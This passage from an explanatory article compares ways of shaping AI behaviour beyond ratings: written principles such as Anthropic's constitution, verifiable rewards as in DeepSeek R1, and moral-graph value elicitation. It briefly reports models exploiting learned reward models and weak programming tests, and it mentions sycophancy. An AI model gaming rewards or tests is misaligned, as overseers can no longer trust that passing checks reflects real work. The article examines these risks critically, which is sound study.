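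Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection. That standard is close to Harsanyi's true preferences, and it gives Claude a reason to withhold some answers that would earn a quick thumbs-up.

Written principles have two advantages over ratings. Outsiders can read them and object to them, which they can't do with a million ratings. A company can also correct a principle directly, without waiting for its raters' tastes to change.

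The company still relies on human judgement when it drafts the principles, ranks them and decides how they apply. A principle favouring kindness and one favouring honesty may lead to different answers to the man with back pain. The model that compares answers also learned its idea of kindness from human writing, and perhaps from earlier ratings. Principles do not supply missing knowledge, so an instruction to prefer the more accurate answer helps with the Suez question only if the judge knows the date or looks it up.

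### Checkable answers

A computer can check the answers to some questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the key, or if its program passes a set of tests, regardless of how confident the response sounds.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model largely this way in 2025. Its researchers avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they expected the model to learn to exploit them during large-scale training. They still used preference-based reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, where they had no such check.

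Shapira and colleagues explain that if a checker favours a bad answer, someone has specified the checker wrongly and can in principle fix it. A reward model fitted to ratings, however, may favour a bad answer because it accurately reflects the raters' preferences.

A check could correct the Suez ratings if it has enough weight. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.405 higher than the correct one. Suppose the developers add a reward for the correct date, start from a policy that gives both answers equally often, and train with β = 0.1.

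| Extra reward for the correct date | Score lead | How often the policy gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answer, by 0.405 | 98% |
| 0.3 | Wrong answer, by 0.105 | 74% |
| 1 | Correct answer, by 0.595 | 0.3% |

People still choose the weight and write the answer keys and tests. If the tests are weak, a model can learn to exploit them, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Most answers contain more than a checkable fact. A computer can confirm the year in an answer about the canal, but not whether the answer explained the canal's importance fairly or left out something the reader needed. If developers reward only what they can check, training does not push the model to improve the rest.

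### Considered judgements

For questions about values, developers could ask people for more than a quick reaction. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried it on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three prompts chosen to be divisive, including a request for advice about abortion.

A chatbot interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should pay attention to when replying to the prompt, and turned the interview into a short description of a value. One person might want the reply to help a girl work out what she herself believes, and another might want it to point her towards people she can trust. Instead of rating finished answers, participants then read stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

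These judgements form what the researchers call a moral graph. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser in that situation. A chatbot would follow the values that rank as wisest in the graph for its situation.

The graph can give weight to experience in a way that simple majority votes on answers may not. The researchers report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had labeled those people experts. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest.

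Those percentages are themselves ratings, and they show that people approved of the process, not that it found wiser values. The judgements about wisdom are comparisons too, so participants could share a mistake about them just as they could about a date. The researchers chose the prompts, and a language model interviewed participants and helped put their values into words, which may have influenced what they endorsed. The study covered how to collect and combine people's values, but not how to train a model on the result, so it doesn't show whether the graph would lead to better answers.
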